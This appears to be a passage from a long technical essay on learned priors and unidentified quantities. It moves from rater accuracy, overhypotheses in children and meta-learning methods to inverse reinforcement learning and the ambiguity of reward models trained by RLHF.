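Treating the mean share as the true one makes the odds too high. It gives 20:2, or 10:1, for each rater and 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000:1, for all three together, because it treats the raters as unrelated when they are connected through the unknown share. If the first new rater turned out to be inverted, this would suggest that inverted raters are more common than they had seemed, so the second would be more likely to be inverted too. The odds for the three raters in turn are therefore 20:2, 21:3 and 22:4, or 10, 7 and 5.5, which multiply to 385. Treating an estimated prior variance as known produces the same overconfidence, and in both cases it shrinks with more earlier cases. If 190 of 200 earlier raters had been accurate, using the mean share would give about 5,200:1, and accounting for uncertainty in the share would give about 4,100:1.

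The learned prior makes the new raters' judgements usable. Suppose all three call a statement true, and it had even odds beforehand. The odds are now 729:1 that it is true if the raters are accurate, and 729:1 that it is false if they are inverted. Someone who thinks the raters are equally likely to be accurate or inverted stays at 50%. With odds of 385:1 that they are accurate, the probability that the statement is true becomes 99.6%. Someone with the reverse experience, in which 19 of 20 earlier raters were inverted, should conclude from the same three judgements that the statement is almost certainly false.

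Agreement between the raters also changes the belief about whether each one is accurate. The probability that the first rater is accurate is 91% before any of the new ratings are seen, and 99.7% once it is clear that all three raters are of the same kind, although nobody has checked any of his answers. The data established that the raters are alike (a), and the prior determined what that implies about their accuracy (b).

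The learned prior required earlier cases with known answers and grounds for thinking that the new raters are like the old ones, neither of which could come from the new ratings. If the earlier raters had also gone unchecked, they would only have made a larger group that was all accurate, all inverted, or split into two opposed camps, with no way to tell which camp was right. The likeness between old and new raters is the exchangeability assumption again, and it can fail in ways that more earlier raters would not reveal. If there is a 1% chance that the new raters' form had the "true" and "false" boxes printed the wrong way round, which would invert all three raters, the odds fall from 385:1 to about 79:1. Even if a million earlier raters had all been accurate, the odds could not rise much above 99:1.

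Another assumption is that raters' errors are independent. Three raters who learned the same false facts at school will agree with each other about them, and will be wrong on those statements without being inverted in general. Walter and Irwig noticed that two of their three radiologists had very similar estimated error rates, and acknowledged that errors common to both could explain the results. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the independence assumption a simplification that has still proved very useful.

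Checking even one of the new raters' answers, where possible, is a better use of effort than collecting more unlabelled ones. If three raters correctly judge one statement whose answer is known, the odds that all three are accurate rise by a factor of 729, which is more than the 20 earlier raters achieved.

### Reporting a range

When nobody has relevant earlier cases, analysts can avoid choosing a single prior on b. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into a revisable part, P(a), and an unrevisable part, P(b | a). They keep one prior for P(a) but allow every possible P(b | a). They apply Bayes' rule to each resulting prior and report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of a claim. If the lowest is 60%, the claim is at least 60% probable whatever anyone believes about b given a.

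In the variance example, suppose the statistician has enough groups to know that the total variance is 9, but knows only that the noise variance is between 3 and 5. The variance of the real differences is then between 4 and 6. For the group with a reading of 16, in a population with a mean of 10, the estimate lies between 12.7 and 14. If she knew nothing about the noise, the estimate could be anywhere from 10 to 16.

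A single prior would give a narrower answer, but the extra precision would not come from the data. If the statistician spread her belief evenly between 4 and 6, her central 90% interval for the variance of the real differences would run from 4.1 to 5.9. Data from another million groups would not change that interval, even though the data do nothing to exclude 4.05. Giacomini and Kitagawa found this to be a practical problem in a standard economic model of the effects of monetary policy. Economists often assume only the signs of certain effects and put a supposedly uninformative prior on the rest. The sign assumptions alone did little to narrow the answer, so the usual Bayesian results came largely from the prior.

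For the three raters, the range is almost useless. The probability that they are all accurate could be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability that a statement they all call true is true could be anything from 0.1% to 99.9%. The raters are still almost certainly all of the same kind, because that conclusion doesn't depend on b. But that isn't enough to decide whether to print the statement, and 20 checked raters from the same population are a good reason to use the learned prior.

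A range is preferable when there are no such cases, when the new raters come from somewhere else, or when the result is for readers who would not accept each other's priors. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) makes a similar distinction. A prior on the unidentified quantity is a convenient way to include outside information, but a researcher who finds one hard to specify can instead report just the set of values compatible with the data. Researchers are still developing methods for doing this, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proposes one for economic models in which people choose among a few options.

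Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether people should use one prior or many, and suggest reporting both results so that readers can see how much the prior contributes. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both be poor descriptions of what a researcher knows, and propose using a limited set of priors instead. Someone who thought the new raters were roughly like the old ones, but didn't trust the comparison enough to defend 385:1, might allow any odds from 20:1 upwards. The probability that all three raters are accurate would then be at least 95%.

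## Learning how to learn in people and machines, from the 1990s

The statisticians in the earlier sections learned numbers, such as a mean, a variance or the share of raters who are accurate. A learner can also learn what kind of hypothesis to expect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. She then draws one black marble from another bag in the stack. One marble is normally weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but she now has good reason to think that all the marbles in this one are black. Her inference rests on the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour, which Goodman called an overhypothesis. Psychologists later used the word for any abstract knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses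 a learner considers.

### One marble from a new bag

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned Goodman's example into a calculation. Their model describes a stack by two numbers. β is the average share of black marbles across all the bags, and α measures how mixed the individual bags are. If α is small, nearly every bag is all one colour. If α is large, every bag contains about the same mixture. For a learner who knows both numbers and has drawn n marbles from a bag, x of them black, the probability that the next one is black is

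(αβ + x) / (α + n)

This is the shrinkage formula in another form. It pulls the bag's observed share of black marbles towards β, which gets the same weight as α observed marbles. Suppose half the marbles in the stack are black and the learner has drawn one black marble from a new bag. The probability that the next marble is black is 55% if α = 10 and 95% if α = 0.1.

The learner has to work out α and β from earlier bags, so the model has a third level, a prior on these two numbers. Kemp and colleagues made all values of β equally probable and gave α an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then fitted the model to 20 bags, ten all black and ten all white. After one black marble from a new bag, the model's expected share of black marbles in that bag was 99%. With α fixed at 1 and β at ½, the formula gives 75%, whatever the earlier bags contained.

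People make similar distinctions. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. They often explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe while weight varies a lot. Kemp and colleagues' model produced the same pattern after they gave it data on 20 tribes, each with uniform skin colour but a mix of obese and non-obese members. The version with fixed numbers treated the two features alike.

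How quickly a learner can discover that bags are uniform depends on how the marbles are spread over the bags. With 64 marbles, every bag uniform and β fixed at ½, the likelihood ratio favouring α = 0.1 over α = 1 is about 17:1 if 32 marbles come from each of two bags. It is about 2,200:1 if two marbles come from each of 32 bags, because each pair is a separate test of whether marbles in the same bag match. With one marble from each of 64 bags, the ratio is 1:1 because no bag has a second marble to compare. The data then cannot identify α, just as one reading per group cannot separate real differences from noise. Kemp and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations and predicted that two examples per category would be the best way to teach children an overhypothesis.

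They also found that a learner can know more about bags in general than about any particular bag. Suppose a learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and gets 22 mixed pairs, five black pairs and five white pairs. Two draws reveal little about any one bag, but the 32 pairs together show fairly clearly that the bags contain both colors. Abstract knowledge that appears very early in childhood may therefore look innate when the child has learned it from many observations that were each hard to interpret.

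Someone who has seen only all-black and all-white bags of marbles could conclude that every bag holds a single colour, or that every bag is either all black or all white. Drawing a green marble from a new bag shows how these beliefs differ. Someone who holds the first will expect more green marbles from that bag, while someone who holds the second will not know what to expect. For their model to predict more green marbles, Kemp and colleagues had to allow for colours absent from its earlier data. They also had to specify the form of each level and the prior at the top, and they do not claim that overhypotheses can come "out of thin air".

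### Teaching children to look at shape

By about the age of two, English-speaking children tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape. If they are shown an unfamiliar object and told it is a "dax", they will apply the name to an object with the same shape and a different colour before one with the same colour and a different shape. This shape bias works because most of the first nouns children learn refer to things with a characteristic shape. But a convincing demonstration of what an object is for can outweigh its shape.

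Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested whether children acquire the bias from the names they learn. They recruited 16 children aged 17 months, too young to show it reliably, and assigned eight to training. Once a week for seven weeks, each trained child played with four pairs of objects while an experimenter repeatedly named them. The two objects called "zup", for instance, had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Halfway through each game, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape and told the child it was not, for example, a zup.

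In the eighth week the experimenter held up a zup and asked for another one from three new objects, which matched it in shape, colour or texture. Trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and untrained children 36%, where guessing would give 33%. The test in the ninth week used unfamiliar objects with new names, so the children could not rely on what they knew about zups. The trained group still chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the untrained group. The first test showed that the trained children had learned about particular categories, and the second showed that they had also learned something about named categories in general, which is the overhypothesis.

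Parents also filled in vocabulary checklists. Over the eight weeks, the trained children gained an average of 41 names for objects and the untrained children 14, but the two groups did not differ in other kinds of words. Training on four made-up categories had apparently helped children learn real nouns at home. But parents who brought a child in for weekly naming games might have started playing them at home too, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which all 24 children had weekly sessions.

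One group of eight repeated the original training. A second group heard names for the same objects, regrouped so that two categories were based on colour and two on texture. A third group played with the original pairs while the experimenter used phrases like "here is one, here is another" instead of names.

| Group in the second experiment | Chose by the trained property, familiar objects | Chose by shape, new objects and names |
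|---|---|---|
| Named, all categories by shape | 66% | 65% |
| Named, by colour or texture | 67% | 34% |
| Same shapes, no names | 62% | 32% |

All three groups learned about the categories they were shown, but only the first applied what it had learned to new ones. Only that group's vocabulary of object names grew faster, which makes it less likely that the parents were responsible. The groups were small, the vocabulary figures came from parents' reports, and the training categories were more regular than real ones. Still, the difference on new names appeared in both experiments, and the controls rule out practice with the objects alone as the explanation.

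Kemp and colleagues' model does not easily explain the result for the unnamed group. It reproduces the preference for shape after the original training, but it predicts that children who knew which objects belonged together would have learned the overhypothesis without names. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children in the unnamed group may not have realised that each pair was meant to be a category. Smith and colleagues concluded that the names were crucial. On either view, the children needed information about which objects belonged together, and in this experiment the names supplied it.

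A general preference for shape would mislead a child about sand or water. Kemp and colleagues therefore built a second version of their model that sorts categories into kinds, each with its own α and β, without being given the number of kinds. From just two categories of solid objects and two of substances, it learned to generalise by shape for solids and by material for substances. Children can also learn two such rules. Susan Jones and Linda Smith taught them to extend names by shape and texture for objects with eyes, and by shape alone for objects without. But when another researcher tried to teach some children an early shape bias and others a material bias, only the first group learned theirs, so some overhypotheses may be harder to acquire than others.

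*Higher order knowledge*, a set of lecture slides, describes experiments in which adults learned arbitrary overhypotheses about unfamiliar symbols. They could learn two at once when all the examples were on the screen and the features were few or conspicuous, but not when they had to remember the examples, even after an explicit hint. People with limited memory may therefore be unable to learn everything that a Bayesian calculation shows the evidence supports.

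Young children may learn other expectations about language in the same way. For example, they often assume that an unfamiliar word does not refer to something that already has a name. This assumption is weaker in bilingual children, who have two names for most things. The linguist Simon Kirby, in *Hierarchical models and learning to learn*, has a hunch that researchers may be greatly underestimating how much such learned biases help children learn language quickly.

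### How many tasks, and how many examples of each

In the 1990s the computer scientist Jonathan Baxter worked out how much data a machine would need to learn its own bias. He assumed that the machine faces a stream of related tasks, such as recognising one person's face after another. With only one task, learning the bias would be no different from learning the task, because the ideal bias would already contain the solution. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) therefore defines a good bias as one that suits the whole population of tasks.

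His main example is a neural network in two parts. The first turns an image into a short list of k features, such as the distance between the eyes, and has W adjustable weights that all the tasks share. The second part combines the k features into an answer and has its own small set of weights for each task. Suppose that the learner sees n tasks, with m examples of each. If ε is the acceptable error in estimating performance and δ the acceptable chance of a misleading sample, it is enough for m to be of the order of

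(1/ε²) × [(k + 1 + W/n) × log(1/ε) + (1/n) × log(1/δ)]

For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples per task therefore scales as k + W/n. The tasks share the examples needed to find good features, but each task needs its own examples to learn how to combine them. With ten features (k) and 10,000 shared weights (W), and ignoring constants, one task alone would need about 10,010 examples, a hundred tasks would need 110 each, and ten thousand tasks would need 11 each. A new task that uses the finished features needs about ten. If there were no shared part to learn, W would be zero and extra tasks would not help.

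This is an upper limit on the sample the learner needs, so a smaller one might be enough. Baxter also proved a lower limit of the same form for features that are either on or off, so the saving is real in that case.

A hundred tasks can share features with each other without those features being any good for the next task. For a guarantee about new tasks, Baxter also requires n to be of the order of

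(1/ε²) × [W × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

With 10,000 weights and ε = 0.1, this comes to more than two million tasks. In practice, far fewer may be enough. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was successfully used to learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee assumes that weights and errors are bounded and that the learner can find features with low error on the training tasks. Its most important assumption is that the old and new tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. Even then, it holds only on average across new tasks. If the best achievable error averages 2% across new tasks, it could still be 20% or more on as many as one in ten of them.

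The theorem also ensures only that performance on the training tasks is a reliable guide to performance on new ones. If no small set of features suits the tasks, the learner will find that its features are poor but won't be able to improve them. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview written in the 1990s, calls the choice of candidates the "hyper-bias" and grants that someone still has to guess it. Learning a bias does not refute David Hume's argument that nothing justifies induction in advance, but it means the guess can assume much less. It is easier to suppose that some small set of features exists than to say what the features are.

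### A learned starting point

Machine learning researchers now call this meta-learning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a widely used method that learns a network's starting weights. On each practice task, the program takes a few steps of gradient descent from the current starting weights, using some of the task's examples. It then measures the error on other examples from the same task and adjusts the starting weights so that the same few steps would have led to a lower error. After many practice tasks, the network can adapt to a new one from a handful of examples.

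In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018), Grant, Finn and colleagues showed that the starting point acts as the centre of a prior. A network that takes only a few steps cannot move far, so it ends up at a compromise between the starting point and the new data.

The simplest case is the estimation of one group's mean from one reading. Suppose that each step covers a fixed fraction s of the remaining distance to the reading z. Starting from M, after t steps the estimate is

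M + [1 − (1 − s)ᵗ] × (z − M)

This is the shrinkage formula with B = 1 − (1 − s)ᵗ. In the earlier example, with a prior mean of 10, B was 5/9 and a reading of 16 gave an estimate of 13.3. Two steps that each cover a third of the remaining distance go from 10 to 12 and then to 13.3, so stopping there has the same effect as using that prior. Given enough practice groups, with a second reading of each to check against, the method would learn 10 as the starting point. If it could also adjust the step size, it would learn to move five-ninths of the way to the reading.

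The match is exact for this example and for linear models with squared error. In a large neural network it is only approximate, because the direction and effect of each step depend on the weights. The method also produces a single set of weights rather than a full posterior, so on its own it gives no estimate of how uncertain the learner should be. Grant and colleagues proposed a modification that accounts for some of this uncertainty.

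### Practising on simulated data

Another approach trains a network to do the whole Bayesian calculation in one step. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2022) called this a prior-data fitted network in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. To create each artificial dataset, a program picks a hypothesis at random, uses it to produce examples with answers, and hides one answer. The network receives the other examples and must give probabilities for the hidden answer. After training on a very large number of these datasets, it can make predictions on a real one immediately, without changing its weights.

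A simple example shows why these predictions approximate Bayes' rule. Suppose the program fills a bag with marbles, choosing the share of black ones uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and draws two. In the simulated cases where the first marble is black, the second is black two-thirds of the time. Training penalises the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. In these cases, the average penalty is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.84 for 90%, and 0.64 for two-thirds, which is the lowest possible. The network therefore learns to predict two-thirds, as Bayes' rule does for this prior. The same argument works for any generating program, including one whose posterior nobody could calculate directly.

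The best-known network of this kind, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables, such as a spreadsheet of patients with a column for the diagnosis. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained it on millions of artificial tables generated by random networks of causes and effects. They reported that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest alternatives did after four hours of tuning.

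The developers ran these tests themselves. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025) also found the model highly accurate on small and medium-sized tables, but weaker on tables with very many columns, categories or rows. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, released version 2.5 in November 2025 and raised the intended limits from 10,000 rows and 500 columns to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

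More data may not correct a bad prior in such a network, although an exact Bayesian who gives the truth some prior probability will usually approach it as examples accumulate. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) showed that the usual design ensures that random variation in the predictions dies away with more examples, but not that systematic error does. The network only approximates Bayes' rule, and it was trained to do so on datasets of certain sizes and kinds.

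TabPFN also may not have learned a prior in the same sense as the children. The children got theirs from experience with real names and objects. TabPFN's designers wrote a program that expresses what they think tables are like, and the network learned its prior from that program. Its prior comes from experience only to the extent that the designers revised the program after seeing how the network did on real tables with known answers.

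### A learning rule that needs no labels

Meta-learning can even produce a method for learning from raw data. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used two levels of training to learn a rule for turning unlabelled images into useful features. Researchers usually choose a stand-in goal instead, such as reconstructing a damaged image, and hope that a network that achieves it will also learn useful features.

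At the lower level, a network with random weights receives unlabelled images, and the rule changes each weight according to the activity of the neurons it connects. The rule is a small neural network with adjustable settings. After many changes, the program fits a simple classifier to the trained network's features for a few labelled images and measures the classifier's error on other labelled images. At the upper level, the program traces that error back through the lower-level training to work out how each of the rule's settings affected the error, and adjusts the settings. Then it starts again with a new random network.

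The finished rule trains a network on a new collection of images without using labels. Metz and colleagues found that the resulting features were useful and sometimes better than those from existing unsupervised methods. The rule also worked on networks with different numbers of layers and neurons from the ones it was trained on.

But labels had guided every adjustment to the rule. Unlabelled photographs do not show whether someone will want to sort them by animal, background or lighting. Training on the upper-level labels favoured features that helped to sort images by the objects in them, so the rule has a built-in assumption that the next user will want to sort by object too. As with the 20 checked raters, people had given the feedback on earlier problems. A user who wanted to sort by lighting might find the features useless, and the rule could not have detected this from the photographs.

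### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Metz and colleagues also tried the rule on text, although they had trained it only on images. Early in training, the rule produced useful features from film reviews, but with more training it got better at images and stopped working on the reviews. Baxter's guarantee does not cover this case, because film reviews are not drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Training on more tasks of one kind makes a prior more confident, which helps only if the new task is of the same kind.

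The damage depends on what feedback the new task provides. In the example of the uniform bags, the next bag might come from a different factory, which mixes its colours equally. After one black marble, the learner would expect the share of black to be 99% and be badly wrong. But if the second marble is white, her estimate drops to 50% at once, because uniform bags can't contain both colours. A learned starting point is nearly as easy to correct. If a new group has a reading of 40, two steps from 10 lead only to 26.7, but ten steps lead to 39.5. It is hard to know when to take the extra steps, because a reading of 40 could be an accident, but repeated readings of the group would settle that.

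Children can recover from learning a wrong rule in the same way. Smith and colleagues expected that suitable training could teach children to extend names by properties other than shape. But they expected this to speed up word learning outside the laboratory only if real categories followed the same pattern. A child who applied the wrong rule at home would hear adults using the words differently.

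The unlabelled photographs provide no such correction. The rule would keep finding features that help to identify objects, and a million more photographs would only make it better at that. Somebody would have to label a few photographs by lighting and test the features on them to discover that the user wanted something else.

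## Inferring what people want from what they do, from 2000

A machine often has to work out what people want from their behaviour alone. Behaviour is plentiful, but each choice depends both on what a person wants and on how well she goes about getting it. For example, a driver who takes the long way home may like the scenery, or she may not know the short cut.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

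In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward function, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, gives methods for this, assuming that the observed behaviour earns as much of the unknown reward as possible.

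Ng and Russell found that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome is worth the same, all behaviour is equally good, so a constant reward fits anything a person does. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule is sensible, but it is an inductive bias that they supplied. Ramachandran and Amir later made the role of such assumptions explicit by starting with a prior over rewards and updating it on an expert's actions.

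Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguity disappears with more varied observations. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, that doesn't show whether she likes juice, but an observer could find out by watching her choose from a menu that includes it.

A different assumption about how people choose can also rule out rewards. Many researchers now assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. A noisily rational person who valued everything equally would choose at random, so a constant reward could not explain why she nearly always takes tea. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this point to counter the impression that rewards can never be identified. But the assumption helps only if people actually choose this way.

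### The perverse tea drinker

Suppose a woman always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. She might value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and pick whatever she values most. Or she might value tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and pick whatever she values least. Both explanations predict that she will take tea, but a robot designed to please her should bring tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

Noise doesn't help to separate the explanations. In the usual model of noisy rationality,

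log-odds of choosing tea = β × (value of tea − value of coffee)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she takes tea on 90% of mornings, the log-odds are 2.2. Tea could be better by 2.2 with β = 1, better by 22 with β = 0.1, or worse by 2.2 with β = −1. More mornings would only give a more precise estimate of the product, because the way it divides into β and a difference in value is unidentified.

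Watching her in other situations doesn't help either if she is equally perverse in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the process that turns a reward R into behaviour a planner, p. The negative planner −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its opposite, so −p with −R always produces the same behaviour as p with R.

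If the planner can be anything, behaviour rules out no reward, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and does exactly what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which it does at least half as badly as possible. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between tea and coffee would bring the wrong drink half the time, and no other rule could guarantee a better result.

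### Simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a prior favouring simple explanations fails to reject perverse planners, even though these planners look contrived. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

The argument starts with the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward gives the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than the program for the pair. A few more instructions then turn the behaviour into any of three degenerate pairs:

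- a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- the second pair with both signs reversed.

All three are therefore nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the person's true reward and their true planner gives another explanation about as simple as the true one, because the reversal adds only a short instruction.

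The theorem assumes the machine has information about what the person would do in every situation, so more observation could not overturn the result. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. A language could be designed to make the true pair the shortest program, but its designer would already have to know that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of simplicity that include running time, and the same problem arose.

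Even a small difference in simplicity can make one pair much more probable than the other. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra binary digit in its program, so if the minus signs added ten digits, the odds would be about 1,000:1 in favour of the pair without them. The proof limits the difference in length but doesn't establish which pair is longer, so simplicity might favour the right sign or the wrong one.

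Even if it favoured the right one, the degenerate pairs would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these are much simpler than the true pair. A true account of a person's planning would have to specify every bias and its size. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't contain the answer. If the true pair needed 100 more binary digits than a degenerate one, the prior odds against it would be about 10³⁰ to one.

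The theorem concerns outward behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning what a person wants from how they arrive at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Alice calls. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she expected to win and presumably wants the money, but if she went by Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose and presumably wants to flatter him. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which she wants, but they would have to know which parts referred to the cards and which to Bob.

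In practice her friends could probably tell from how she behaves on other occasions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who judge each other this way already share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

### Learning how people make mistakes

A program can learn such an assumption from cases where it knows what people want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A program that assumed people make only random errors could not tell whether she had underestimated the work or wanted to be late. If it had seen people underestimate other jobs in cases where it knew their goals, it could make the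 right correction.

The experiment used simulated people as demonstrators, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Each demonstrator moved around a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. There were 12 kinds of demonstrator. One planned perfectly, and five had systematic biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

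Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's moves from the map and the rewards. In one version, they trained it on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, which had no known rewards, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's moves. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

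| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Average for all 12 | Perfect demonstrator | Same demonstrator with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned from a near-perfect start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

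Both learned models did better on average than either fixed assumption, mainly because each fixed assumption did badly when it was wrong. The last row shows the theorem in practice. This version had neither known rewards nor a near-perfect starting point, and its inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet it predicted behaviour best. On new maps it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 62.0% for the network trained on known rewards. Choosing the model that best predicted the data would therefore have meant choosing the one whose inferred rewards were worst.

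Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about learned models, because the network planned poorly. When they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The calculation also beat the learned models for the five biased demonstrators without noise. But it scored only 8.7% when the otherwise perfect demonstrator was noisy. In this experiment, assuming how the demonstrator plans worked better than learning it when the assumption was roughly correct, and much worse when it was badly wrong.

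The method also assumes that people plan the same way whether or not their rewards are known. The simulated demonstrators were built to do this. But real people may be experts at one task and beginners at another, and the researchers acknowledged that the assumption was very strong.

### Learning what people tend to want

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a prior over rewards instead. They assumed noisy rationality and asked how a program could infer the reward for a new task from a few demonstrations. People who use a house for different purposes still want many of the same things, such as not bumping into furniture. The researchers used the meta-learning method for finding a network's starting point to find a good one for a network that computes rewards from images.

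The main test took place in simulated houses. The easier tasks were to go to an object or a room, and the harder ones were to pick up an object and take it somewhere else. The program trained on 1,004 tasks and then received five demonstrations of each new task. In houses it had seen before, it succeeded at 52.3% of the harder tasks, compared with 42.4% for a network that learned each reward from scratch. In new houses, the figures were 56.3% and 48.1%. The gain on the easier tasks was only one to three percentage points.

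Training on earlier tasks did not automatically help. A network trained to do well on all of them on average, and then adjusted to the new task, succeeded at only 37.3% of the harder tasks in familiar houses, which is worse than starting from scratch. The meta-learned network had learned a starting point from which five demonstrations were informative, although its success rate on the new tasks was only 6.0% before it saw them.

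In a simpler world of small maps, learning from scratch caught up after 20 or more demonstrations, as one would expect if the prior makes up for a shortage of data. The prior doesn't solve the problem of the perverse tea drinker. The program treats demonstrators as noisily rational, so if all the training demonstrators had been perverse, it would have learned a prior over rewards with the wrong sign, and more demonstrations would have made it more confident.

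### What comparisons leave open

Most recent work on learning rewards uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people choose the better of two outputs, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the AI system to score well on that model. The formula for predicting choices is usually the one for tea and coffee, with two outputs in place of the drinks.

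*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the ambiguity of rewards the main obstacle to using them for anything beyond imitating people or designing rewards. It proposes a robust approach, for the same reason one might report a range of posteriors when the data can't support just one.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Suppose people compare video clips of a robot walking to a door, and judge each clip by its total reward. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips they prefer. But if the reward for each step was -1, it is now 1, so the robot gets more reward by dawdling than by hurrying. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that adding 50 artificially labelled comparisons, designed to compensate for this kind of ambiguity, more often led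 to rewards that produced near-optimal behaviour.

People may also judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by its total reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that assuming raters judge this way makes rewards easier to identify. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* trained people to give preferences in the way a chosen model assumes. This could make the model more accurate, but it also means the developer decides what the preferences should express.

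Other quantities need a different kind of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's value with a mean and a standard deviation, since people may agree about one answer and disagree about another. If two answers have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, raters prefer the first 76% of the time. Doubling the means and standard deviations leaves the 76% unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine their scale.

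The paper proves that judgements of single answers against two fixed standards are enough to determine an answer's mean and standard deviation. Suppose an answer counts as acceptable above 0 and excellent above 1. If 84% of judgements call it acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it excellent, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The result depends on everyone applying the same two standards.

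Neither remedy separates what raters value from the mistakes they make. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a rater's choice as a mixture of her considered judgement and a default, which is what she would choose without looking closely. In simplified form,

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Suppose 73% of raters prefer the longer of two answers, which is a log-odds of 1. With attention fixed at 1, the longer answer may be better by 1 with no default, equally good with a default of 1 in favour of length, or worse by 1 with a default of 2 in favour of length. The paper proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparisons exactly. A larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind therefore can't recover the considered judgement. A prior can't either, unless it contains information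 that separates values from defaults.

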